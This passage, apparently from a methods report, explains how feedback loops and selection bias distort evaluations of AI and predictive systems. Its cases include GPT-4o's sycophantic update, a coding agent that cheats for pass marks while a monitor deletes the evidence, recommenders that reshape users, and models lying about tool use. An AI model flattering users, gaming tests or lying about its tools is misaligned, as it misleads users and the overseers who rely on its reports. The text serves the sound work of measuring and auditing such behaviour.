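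The researchers also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, the model is useless for making decisions in this setting, because using it has changed no outcomes. In the constructed example, the warning program's predictions could have stayed accurate only if the treatment it prompted had no effect.

### Patrols that create the records for later patrols

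In the medical examples, the system changed what happened to patients. A patrol program can distort its own data even if it has no effect on crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with one police officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes on record in neighbourhood A and black balls for those in B. Each day proceeds as follows:

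1. The program draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood, then puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

The neighbourhood that the officer doesn't visit produces no record. If the two crime rates are equal, the program never learns this, and the long-run share of patrols sent to neighbourhood A is random, with a distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start.

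Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn starts half red and half black, B should get 11/21, or about 52%, of the new balls. Once B has 60% of the balls, it gets about 62% of the new ones. B's share of new balls is always larger than its existing share, so its share of the urn keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the program will send all patrols to B, even though its crime rate is only one percentage point higher.

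Residents' crime reports do not depend on where the officer goes, so adding them weakens the feedback loop. But it does not remove the bias, even if residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere.

The correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If a neighbourhood gets 90% of patrols, the program drops 90% of the discoveries from there. Suppose both neighbourhoods have a 10% crime rate and A gets 900 of 1,000 visits. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After dropping 90% of the first and 10% of the second, the program adds nine from each, which correctly shows that the rates are equal. In general, the chances of adding a record are

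for A: share of patrols in A × crime rate in A × share of patrols in B

for B: share of patrols in B × crime rate in B × share of patrols in A

Both lines contain the two shares of patrols, which cancel, so the ratio of new records equals the ratio of crime rates. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of the patrol rate would have a similar effect without discarding data. Reports from residents need no such correction, but they must count fully whether or not the officer was there.

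The researchers tested this correction using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. When patrols were split between the two neighbourhoods with the most past incidents, the estimates implied that the top one should receive 56.7%. Using only officers' discoveries, the uncorrected urn sent it 100%, while the corrected one settled near the right share. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program, over 300 one-year runs. Its allocations varied widely and did not settle at the correct share. Filtering its input brought them close to that share on average, but they remained noisy.

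These results come from simulations, and the correction assumes that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go. If they search harder in one neighbourhood, the correction will account for the number of visits but not for the extra searching. It also requires occasional visits to both neighbourhoods, since no adjustment can recover crimes from a neighbourhood that officers never enter.

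AI companies can create the same feedback loop when they decide which runs to audit. If reviewers choose teams by how many failures they found there before, a small early difference can make one team's agent appear uniquely unreliable. An analyst might then look for a motive for the agent's misbehaviour there, when the main difference is how often reviewers check that team's runs.

### Training on approval and testing with approval

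In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

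OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before release did not reveal the sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, but none of those that guided the release decision measured it. In small trials comparing versions, people seemed to like the update, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to obtain approval, and then judged the result partly by that approval. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

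Approval can rise without any improvement in the answers. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 50% of candid ones. Training that raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 60% then raises average approval from 52% to 56%. A randomised trial could confirm that the new version caused the increase, but not whether the increase was good for users. A longer trial might help. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI as saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

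OpenAI's account is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once. It also does not show that the model changed users' tastes. In the loop OpenAI describes, people's existing preference for agreement helps shape the next version through training.

OpenAI wrote that the model "aimed to please the user". The episode supports the narrower claim that training had made agreeable answers more likely. Researchers could test for an aim by comparing the model's answers to two groups of people who all ask for honest criticism, one with a visible history of rewarding praise and the other with a visible history of rewarding criticism. A model that sought approval should praise the first group and criticise the second, while one that only had a habit of agreeing would flatter both.

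### Incentive, side effect and aim

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning what its users like, but also by changing what they like or driving away users who are hard to predict. Such shifts are not always bad. A program that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, as its designers intended.

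The researchers distinguish whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. It is present if causing the shift would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learner that would learn to cause the shift, given enough ability and training. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves in the way the incentive favours. If a recommender changes its users but no such incentive shaped its behaviour, the change is a side effect.

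In a small test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the learner should have defected, and ordinary learners almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer training process that ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although nobody had changed their rewards. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round tended to score well, so the outer process copied them. Because this selection favoured a better future, it is hard to say that any one learner aimed at it. Describing the whole training process as seeking that result would predict the behaviour better than describing each learner's own objective.

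Cooperation also arose without an outer process. In three of five runs, a different learning method cooperated 80% to 90% of the time because it mistook the benefit of having cooperated earlier for a benefit of cooperating now. An analyst who saw only the cooperation could easily have concluded that the system was planning ahead.

In a simulated news service, recommenders with the outer process became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation shows that a change in training method can increase the effect on users while the score stays the same. It does not show how often recommendations change users on real services, because the researchers designed the simulation to include that effect.

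A shift in users is not enough to conclude that the system had a goal of causing it, even if the system did cause it and benefited. That conclusion becomes more plausible if the system stops causing the shift once the shift no longer benefits it, and finds another way to cause it when someone blocks the first.

### Tests that break the loop

A random holdout withholds the system, or its output, from randomly chosen cases. In the warning example, the hospital could hide 100 of the 1,000 alerts. If doctors left all of those patients untreated, about 40 would have the complication, giving a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%. That would rule out an untreated risk of 20%. But if doctors noticed the danger in some patients without the alert and treated them, the holdout would measure the risk under ordinary care, which is lower.

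This would lead to about 20 additional complications among those 100 patients. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that hospitals might accept randomisation for nausea after surgery, since it is not life-threatening. Withholding sepsis alerts would be much harder to justify, because studies have linked TREWS to fewer deaths in hospital. Randomising is easier for a hospital that hasn't yet introduced a program and can't start everywhere at once. It can choose at random which wards get the program first and compare them with those still waiting.

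For patrols, the equivalent is to choose some destinations at random. Ensign and colleagues note that sending the officer to a random neighbourhood each day would reveal the true balance of crime. But that could leave a dangerous area without a patrol, and it would subject people elsewhere to police attention just to collect better data.

Delaying updates for some users can show whether a change comes from the model or from the people using it. In a hypothetical example, a company retrains an assistant every week but keeps the original version for a random half of its users. Over ten weeks, approval rises from 70% to 80% among users who get the updates and from 70% to 78% among those who don't. Eight of the ten points therefore came from something other than the updates, such as users learning to write better requests or dissatisfied users leaving. The company should still give everyone urgent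 safety fixes, even though this makes the comparison less clean.

A delay does not reliably remove an incentive to change users. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, replacing weak learners more often led to more of the unwanted cooperation. When a different outer process rewarded the total score over an interval, the cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. The incentive depends on whether the benefits of an earlier change count towards the score by which training selects a system.

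Researchers can also intervene on the loop directly. Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's efforts to improve its situation would benefit the next learner instead. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with few learners and frequent replacement. Context swapping did not work well in the simulated news service.

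Combining such an intervention with a holdout can separate a side effect from the result of an incentive. Suppose that outrage stories attract 20% of clicks on a news site, and that six months later the shares for three random groups of users are:

| What the group sees | Share of clicks on outrage stories |
|---|---|
| Stories in date order, with no recommender | 22% |
| A recommender whose training score comes from other users | 27% |
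| A recommender whose training score comes from the same users | 35% |

In this constructed case, two points of the rise would have happened anyway, five are a side effect of recommendations from a system that training could not reward for changing these users, and the other eight arise when training can reward such changes. The company must train a separate recommender for each of the last two groups, because a model that has already been trained would keep behaving the same way after the incentive was removed. Users in different groups must also have little influence on each other, or the measured differences will be too small. Because context swapping performed poorly in the simulated service, finding no gap between the last two groups would be only weak evidence that no incentive affected the recommendations.

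The eight points would show that the incentive had shaped the recommender, but not that the recommender had the goal of a predictable user base and would pursue it by whatever means worked. To test for that goal, the company could remove outrage stories and retrain the recommender. If it then began steering people towards another easily predicted interest, or driving away those with varied tastes, that would be evidence of the goal, because a learned preference for outrage would not explain either behaviour.

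The ethical objection is strongest here, because the experiment might deliberately expose people to a system that manipulates them. A company can reduce the risk by testing first on simulated users, then on volunteers who have given informed consent, and by stopping the trial if harm reaches a preset level. It can also remove the incentive for some users of an existing service, which is safer than adding it for people not previously exposed to it.

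## Correcting a biased record with weights, models and bounds

Experiments on a live service need the company's cooperation, and nobody can run them on past conversations. An assessor who has only an existing record can still try to correct it. The simplest correction gives more weight to the kinds of case the record under-represents, but it works only if the assessor knows how likely each case was to be recorded. If that chance depended on something nobody measured, a statistical model of the recording process may help. If no such model is credible, the assessor can calculate the highest and lowest failure rates that the missing cases would allow.

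### Weighting the recorded cases

Inverse probability weighting weights each recorded case by one divided by its chance of being recorded. A conversation that had a 5% chance of being recorded therefore counts as 20 conversations, representing itself and 19 similar ones that are missing.

In a constructed example, an assistant fails in 1% of its 10,000 conversations with consumers and 4% of its 10,000 conversations with businesses. The company records half of the consumer conversations but only 5% of the business ones, because most business contracts forbid storing them.

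| Kind of conversation | Recorded | Recorded failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 5,000 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Business | 500 | 20 | 20 | 400 |

The raw failure rate is 70 in 5,500, or 1.27%. The weighted rate is 500 in 20,000, or 2.5%, which is correct.

The weighted rate is also less precise. The 20 business failures account for 400 of the 500 weighted failures, so one more would raise the estimate by 0.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 3.4%, roughly as wide as a random sample of 1,240 conversations would give.

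Weighting by type of customer assumes that, within each type, failed and successful conversations were equally likely to be recorded. Suppose that frustrated users delete their conversations, so that failures are half as likely as successes to stay in the record. The same 5,500 conversations would then imply failure rates of 2.0% for consumers and 7.7% for businesses, or 4.8% overall. If users instead sent in their failures, so that failures were twice as likely as successes to be recorded, the overall rate would be 1.3%. The weighted estimate is 2.5% in every case, and nothing in the record shows which case applies.

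Weighting also fails for any kind of case that had no chance of being recorded. If the company stored no conversations from hospitals, it could not correct for their absence by weighting its other customers' conversations.

### What simulations show about weighting

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) tested weighting on simulated data. They created 10,000 cases and a model that gave the correct probability of a yes-or-no outcome for each. They then hid some outcomes in five different ways. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that were right, and the AUC measures how well it ranked the cases.

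| Which outcomes were visible | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 75% | 0.84 |
| A random half | 75% | 0.84 |
| Mostly those of hard cases | 63% | 0.68 |
| Mostly those of easy cases | 85% | 0.91 |
| All negatives, half the positives | 61% | 0.84 |
| All positives, half the negatives | 86% | 0.84 |

An evaluator who checked only the AUC would therefore notice nothing wrong in the last two situations, even though the model's precision looked much lower or higher than it was. Its predicted probabilities, though correct, would also seem too high in one situation and too low in the other.

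Weighting recovered the true figures in all five situations, including the two in which the outcome itself affected recording. This worked because the researchers had set the recording probabilities and knew them separately for positive and negative cases. The same correction works in the example of the coding agent that cheated in 8% of its runs. If an assessor knows that each cheating run had a 5% chance of getting past the monitor, the 40 that got past it count as 800, and the estimate returns to 8%. The assessor has to get that 5% figure from an audit or some other outside source.

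Corbin and colleagues then trained models on real hospital records to predict the results of three common laboratory tests, and simulated using them to discourage doctors from ordering tests with predictable results. If doctors comply, they skip the easy cases, so only the hard ones have results to judge the model by. In the simulation, this made a model's AUC appear up to 20% lower than it was, which might lead a hospital to abandon a working tool.

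To correct the bias, the researchers withheld some alerts at random. If the program withholds 5% of its alerts, the tests in those cases go ahead and each result gets a weight of 20. The researchers excluded results from cases where a doctor saw the alert and ordered the test anyway, because the doctor might have had reasons missing from the data. The weighted AUC was right on average at every setting, but it varied more as the program withheld fewer alerts. The deployments were simulated, so the study does not show whether real doctors would behave the same way with and without alerts.

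### When the weights are estimates

Assessors usually have to estimate the recording probabilities, for example by modelling which customers allow storage. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (Seaman, White and colleagues, 2012) compares weighting by these estimates with multiple imputation, which fills in the missing values several times. Imputation generally gives more precise results, but it requires a model of the missing data, whereas weighting requires only a model of which cases are complete. If much of the data is missing, a poor model can cause serious bias with either method.

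A doubly robust estimator combines a model of which cases are recorded with a model of outcomes, and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. It starts with the predicted failure rate for every case, recorded or not, then corrects it using the weighted prediction errors in the recorded cases.

In the example, suppose an outcome model wrongly predicts a 2% failure rate for both consumers and businesses. The recorded rate is one percentage point below the prediction for consumers and two points above it for businesses. With the right weights, the average correction is half a point, which raises the estimate to 2.5%. If the model had correctly predicted 1% and 4%, its errors would average zero for each type, and the estimate would be 2.5% even with the wrong weights.

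Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this approach to predicting how well a model will work in a new place, using an old record that is itself incomplete. Each recorded case gets two weights, multiplied together:

weight = (1 / chance of being recorded) × (how common such cases are in the new place / how common they are in the old one)

If the assistant's next market will be 20% consumers and 80% businesses, the weights become 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for consumers and 20 × 1.6 = 32 for businesses. The predicted failure rate is (50 × 0.8 + 20 × 32) / 20,000, or 3.4%.

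The method rests on four assumptions:

- Among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case was recorded is unrelated to its outcome.
- Cases with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both places.
- Every kind of case had some chance of being recorded.
- No kind of case is vastly more common in the new place than in the old one.

Nobody can test the first two from the data.

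Ulichney and Coston used records from a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions. They trained a model on patients from one hospital and estimated its error at three others, where the patients differed in age or ethnicity. They first simulated the outcomes so that they knew the model's true error, and they made outcomes for older patients worse and less likely to be recorded. Their doubly robust estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. But a simpler method did about as well at two hospitals when they measured the typical size of the estimates' errors, which includes random variation as well as bias. The results on this measure for the third hospital were too uncertain to choose between methods.

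They then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For one marker of heart trouble, at two hospitals, correcting only for the missing results gave a much lower estimate of the model's error than also correcting for the change in patients. The choice of method therefore matters, but this comparison can't show which estimate was right, because nobody knows the missing results.

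In another simulation, the researchers added a hidden factor that affected both the outcome and the chance of recording it. Every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger. Using two models did not prevent this, because both used the same recorded features. The researchers suggest that their approach could help evaluate language models from partial user feedback. It has not been tried there, and bias from hidden factors is likely to be severe, because a user's unrecorded annoyance can affect both the rating and whether the user leaves one.

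### Modelling the recording process

James Heckman developed a method for cases in which a hidden factor affects both whether a case is recorded and its outcome. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression. Heckman applied the method to women's employment, where researchers can see wages only for women who have jobs.

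The model has one equation for the outcome and another for whether the outcome is recorded. Each includes a random error, and the two errors may be correlated. If both follow normal distributions, then

average recorded outcome = true average + ρσ × λ

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome's error, and λ depends only on the chance of recording. λ is 1.75 when 10% of cases are recorded and 0.97 when 40% are, and it falls to zero as recording becomes complete. The analyst first estimates each case's chance of being recorded, which requires some information on the unrecorded cases, then calculates λ and includes it in the regression for the outcome.

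To estimate ρσ reliably, the analyst needs a variable that affects recording but not the outcome. In studies of women's wages, economists have used the presence of young children, assuming that children affect whether a woman works but not the wage an employer would offer her. An AI company could create such a variable by randomly choosing which users see a prominent request for feedback.

Suppose that users score an assistant out of 100. Without the request, 10% respond and give an average score of 56.0. With it, 40% respond and the average is 62.3. The average therefore fell by 6.3 points as λ rose by 0.79, so ρσ is about −8, and

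estimated average for all users = 62.3 + 8 × 0.97 ≈ 70

Pooling all the responses would have given 61. The model estimates that unhappy users were more likely to respond, and it estimates what the average would have been if everyone had responded.

The estimate of 70 depends on assuming normal distributions, because the company has no responses from the remaining 60% of users. If the average score rose in a straight line with the response rate, the same two figures would imply an average of about 75. The estimate also assumes that the request doesn't affect the scores themselves. If the request annoyed people into giving lower scores, the company would mistake that effect for evidence about who responds.

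If every user saw the same request, the company would have to estimate two unknowns from one average. An analyst could still fit the model using other information about users, but the answer would then depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distributions. A company should not rely on this method unless it can name a variable that affects only recording.

### Calculating bounds

The economist Charles Manski starts with what the data imply when we assume nothing about the missing cases. Suppose a company knows its system handled 10,000 cases but has records of only 7,000, of which 140 were harmful. If none of the other 3,000 caused harm, the rate is 140 in 10,000, or 1.4%. If all of them did, it is 3,140 in 10,000, or 31.4%. The gap between the two limits always equals the share of cases missing, here 30 percentage points, so only recording more cases or making assumptions about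 the missing ones can narrow it.

A weak assumption can narrow the range a great deal. The rate of harm in the recorded cases is 2%. If the unrecorded cases were at most three times as likely to be harmful, no more than 6% of them, or 180, caused harm. The upper limit then falls to 320 in 10,000, or 3.2%. If the assessor also assumes that the unrecorded cases were at least as likely to be harmful as the recorded ones, the lower limit rises to 2%.

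The factor of three needs a justification, such as an earlier audit of similar cases. Without one, the assessor can work backwards from the decision. If the company would withdraw the system at an overall harm rate of 5%, the unrecorded cases would have to include 360 harmful ones, a rate of 12%, to reach that threshold. The decision therefore changes only if harm was at least six times as common in the unrecorded cases as in the recorded ones. People who disagree about the missing data can then debate whether that is plausible.

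These limits describe the 10,000 cases that took place. A claim about future cases must also allow for chance, which would raise the upper limit of 3.2% to about 3.7%.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used this approach early in the pandemic, when most people had not taken a test and the tests were imperfect. They combined data from Illinois, New York and Italy with assumptions about test accuracy and the infection rate among untested people. They found that infections might be much more common than reported, and that the share of infected people in Italy who died was much lower than reported.

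The same reasoning applies to a company that mainly reviews suspicious runs. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of 10,000 runs and find 200 failures. Without assumptions about the unreviewed runs, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. If unreviewed runs were no more likely to fail than reviewed ones, the overall rate would be at most 20%. Because damaging failures attract more attention, the share of failures that did serious damage may also be too high in the reviewed runs, just as the death rate was too high among confirmed infections.

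### An upper bound that uses more information

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) object in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* that analysts often choose the numbers in such assumptions arbitrarily, and that the resulting bounds can be too wide to use. They instead use differences within the record to estimate how bad the missing cases might be.

Suppose that, in the example of consumers and businesses, the 500 recorded business conversations include 400 from ordinary firms, with 10 failures, and 100 from regulated firms, also with 10 failures. The assessor knows how many conversations the company had with businesses, but not how many of those were with regulated firms. In the worst case, all of them were, and the business failure rate would be 10% instead of 4%. Averaging that with the 1% rate for consumers gives an upper bound of 5.5%.

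The full method reweights the record by the features whose distribution in the target population is known. For the other features that affect selection, it takes the value that makes each combination of data and outcome most common. The analyst also needs the averages and variances of these features in the target population, which help identify which ones affected selection. The bound assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome once these features are taken into account, and that every kind of case in the population appears in the record. In the example, the bound would be too low if regulated firms deleted their failed conversations.

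The researchers tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme, by simulating a biased selection of participants and predicting diseases from the selected records. The bound was at least as high as the true error in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the next best method. This comparison favours a bound over methods that estimate the error itself, because an estimate centred on the truth will often be slightly too low. On average, the new bound exceeded the true error by 0.06 in log loss, a standard measure, while the other methods' estimates were only about 0.01 too low. The bound is therefore more useful for avoiding an underestimate of the error than for finding its most likely value.

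Liu, Wang and Altman tested the method on real selection by using records from one Boston hospital to predict a model's error among All of Us participants. The bound came close to the true error for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the only diseases they could check, but two diseases are little evidence of how reliable the method would be elsewhere. In simulations, small samples and strong selection sometimes made the bound too low, because the record contained too few cases of some kinds. The researchers worked mainly with a few categorical features, such as age group and insurance type, and left applications to language models for later work.

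### Bounds and E-values for incident databases

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases to estimate how much more often failures lead to harm when a system acts with less human oversight. The proposal takes up one paragraph, and they have not tested it on data.

Suppose that there are 1,000 highly automated deployments with 60 known harms, and 1,000 closely supervised ones with 20. The first group appears three times as dangerous. If people reported at least half of the harms in each group, the true numbers are between 60 and 120 in the first and between 20 and 40 in the second. These bounds make the first group between 1.5 and 6 times as dangerous. If people reported at least a third, the range widens to between 1 and 9, so the two groups could be equally dangerous. As few as 5% of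 victims of some consumer frauds complain, so a third is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

Incident databases also don't contain the two figures of 1,000 deployments. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that a real study would need such denominators, along with at least 500 incidents and experts to judge how automated each system was. Without denominators, the bounds apply only to the mix of incidents in the database.

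They also suggest reporting an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away an association. If one group's risk is RR times the other's,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 3, the E-value is 5.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 5.4 times as common in the higher-risk group and made harm 5.4 times as likely. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

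This formula is for confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The main problem with an incident database is selection, which needs a different formula. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, provide one. For each of the two groups being compared, let a be how much the hidden factor can multiply the risk of the outcome, and b how strongly the factor is associated with being in or out of the study. The bias is at most the product, over the two groups, of

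(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

Their main example is a study in Brazil in which the odds of Zika infection were 73.1 times as high for babies with microcephaly, an unusually small head, as for other babies. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Suppose that access to medical care could double or halve the risk of microcephaly, and that the association between access to care and whether a pregnancy continued was 1.7 among infected women and 1.5 among the others. The bias is then at most a factor of 1.26 × 1.20, or 1.51, so the odds ratio corrected for it is at least 48.4.

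To find what would explain away the whole association, Smith and VanderWeele set all four numbers equal:

minimum strength = √RR + √(RR − √RR)

In the Zika study, hidden factors would need a strength of 16.6 for selection to explain the result, and 6.7 to explain even the lower end of its confidence interval, an odds ratio of 13.0. Hidden factors are rarely that strong, so selection is an unlikely explanation. For a risk ratio of 3, however, the required strength is only 2.9, so an analyst who used the E-value of 5.4 would overstate how well the result could withstand selection bias.

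Either figure can look reassuringly large and still mislead, as Kumar and colleagues' registry of agent incidents shows. Real harm appears in 54% of its records of fully autonomous systems and 8% of its records of systems needing human approval, a ratio of 6.75. That ratio gives an E-value of 13 and a minimum strength of 4.6 for selection. But real harm was about 50 times as common in records from actual use as in those from researchers. If 60% of the records of autonomous systems and only 7% of those of systems needing approval came from actual use (illustrative shares), this difference alone would produce the 54% and the 8%. An analyst should therefore compare both figures with the hidden factors likely in the particular database, not with a general idea of what counts as large.

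Incident databases usually have several biases at once. For example, a volunteer may miss incidents that the press never reported and misjudge how autonomous a system was in others. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the E-value to such combinations by calculating the minimum strength that all the biases would need to share to explain away a result. Each bias can be weaker than it would need to be alone. The software in *SelectionBias* (2023) calculates bounds for selection bias under several sets of assumptions, for either the whole population or the selected part of it.

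These tools would suit a study that followed a defined set of deployments and lost track of some of them. When applied to existing incident databases, they can show that a comparison is fragile, but a high E-value is not good evidence that the comparison is sound.

### How much deletion would change the goal

*Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* uses the term "target-adjusted" for an analysis that starts with a result and calculates how strong a bias must be to produce it. An assessor who has attributed a goal to an AI system can do the same by asking how much of the evidence a monitor would have to have deleted for a different goal to fit better.

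In the earlier example of two goals, an agent that wants to do the task (goal A) almost never cheats, while one that wants a pass mark (goal B) cheats in 10% of its runs. The record holds 8,000 honest passes, 1,000 honest failures and 50 cases of cheating. Taken at face value, it favours A by 458 nats. Let d be the share of cheating runs that the monitor deleted. The chance that a run survives is 1 − 0.001d under A and 1 − 0.1d under B, so

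B's lead = −458 + 9,050 × ln[(1 − 0.001d) / (1 − 0.1d)]

The lead is zero when the ratio in square brackets equals exp(458/9,050), or 1.0519. Solving for d gives 0.498, so B fits better if the monitor deleted more than about half of the cheating.

The threshold also depends on what each goal predicts. The more skilled version of A passes 88.9% of its tasks honestly instead of 80%, so B fits better than that version only if the monitor deleted more than 76% of the cheating.

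| Assumed share of cheating deleted | B compared with the original A | B compared with the more skilled A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A leads by 458 nats | A leads by 709 nats |
| 25% | A leads by 231 | A leads by 482 |
| 50% | B leads by 2 | A leads by 249 |
| 75% | B leads by 241 | A leads by 10 |
| 95% | B leads by 437 | B leads by 186 |

The result changes abruptly near the threshold. At an assumed deletion rate of 49%, the odds favour the original A by about 2,000 to 1, and at 51% they favour B by more than 70,000 to 1. An assessor who reported the odds for only one assumed rate would sound almost certain of a conclusion that a slightly different rate would reverse.

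The other outcomes may also be incomplete. Suppose the monitor deleted 95% of the cheating and the company's software discarded half of the honest failures. B's lead over the original A would then fall from 437 nats to 2, and A would soon fit better if the software discarded more of the failures. This is because A predicts twice as many honest failures as B, so losing half of them makes an agent with goal A look like one with goal B.

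If the two original sets of predictions are exactly right, the assessor can estimate the deletion rate from the record. B fits best with a rate of 95%, and then fits better than the best version of A by 296 nats. But an agent with goal A that passed 88.4% of its tasks, failed 11.05% and cheated in 0.55% would match the record perfectly with no deletion. Unless the assessor can rule out such an agent on other grounds, the deletion rate has to come from outside the record.

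A report on the agent's goal should therefore give the threshold beside the best outside estimate of the deletion rate. Suppose an audit estimates the monitor's recall at 60%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 85%, and the company deletes every run the monitor flags. The report could then state that the record favours the pass-mark goal if the monitor deleted at least half of the cheating, or at least 76% if the agent is more skilled than assumed, and that the audit is compatible with rates on both sides of each threshold. It should also state whether the company might have lost any honest failures. Although the estimate of 60% is above the first threshold, this evidence leaves the goal undecided, and calling the agent a pass-mark seeker would hide most of the uncertainty. A larger audit that put the deletion rate between 80% and 90% would favour the pass-mark goal over both versions of the alternative,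 provided no honest failures were missing.

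## Collecting new data that avoid the filters

The coding agent's goal remained unclear because nobody knew what share of its cheating the monitor had deleted. A company that still uses the agent can collect new runs before the monitor acts on them, instead of trying to work out that share from old records.

### A small random sample, taken first

In the example where the agent cheats in 8% of 10,000 tasks, the monitor leaves an archive of 9,240 runs with a cheating rate of 0.43%. Suppose the company had also picked 500 tasks at random as they began, and copied everything the agent did in them to a store that the monitor could not alter. About 40 of those runs would contain cheating, giving an estimate of 8% with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 11%. Even a sample of 50 would contain about four such runs, and its interval of 2% to 19% would still exclude the archive's figure. The archive is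 185 times as large as the sample of 50, but Meng's effective sample size implies that this does little to offset the bias in how its runs were selected.

The company must draw its sample before anyone knows how a run will turn out. If it draws from finished runs instead, the sample will omit runs that crashed or were cancelled. An early draw also can't be affected by whether users later rate, complain about or delete a conversation. But users have already decided whether to adopt the system and which tasks to give it, so the sample describes only current users and their current tasks. It also omits anyone who doesn't let the company store their data.

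For each sampled run, the company should store the model version, the instructions, the conversation so far and the state of any files the agent could change, all of which are needed to rerun the task later with another model. It should also keep the agent's reasoning, the tools' responses and every action the agent attempted, including those the monitor blocked. Because blocked attempts are recorded too, the monitor can keep protecting users while the company collects the sample. The company should also record each run's chance of being sampled, which it will need to weight the results if it samples some kinds of task more heavily.

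The main cost is checking. At 20 minutes a run, one reviewer would need about a month to read 500.

### Simulating a release with real conversations

A sample of current use can't show how a new model will behave, because nobody has used it yet. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

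1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, have an AI grader apply it, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
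5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI already had a set of "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set is useful for stress tests, but it over-represents situations where older models failed, and a new model may fail elsewhere.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use, and compared forecasts with real rates for three releases. Challenging Prompts existed for nine categories, all for forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate in one of these nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these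 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

The two methods differed in five of those cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three concerned extremist content, where the hard prompts had produced no failures from any model and so could not indicate a direction. The other two concerned help with violent crimes. This result favours the simulation, but it rests on only five cases.

For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the simulation did about as well as a simpler forecast that assumed every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is of limited help in deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows beforehand which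 rates will change.

These four categories show how mixed the forecasts were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
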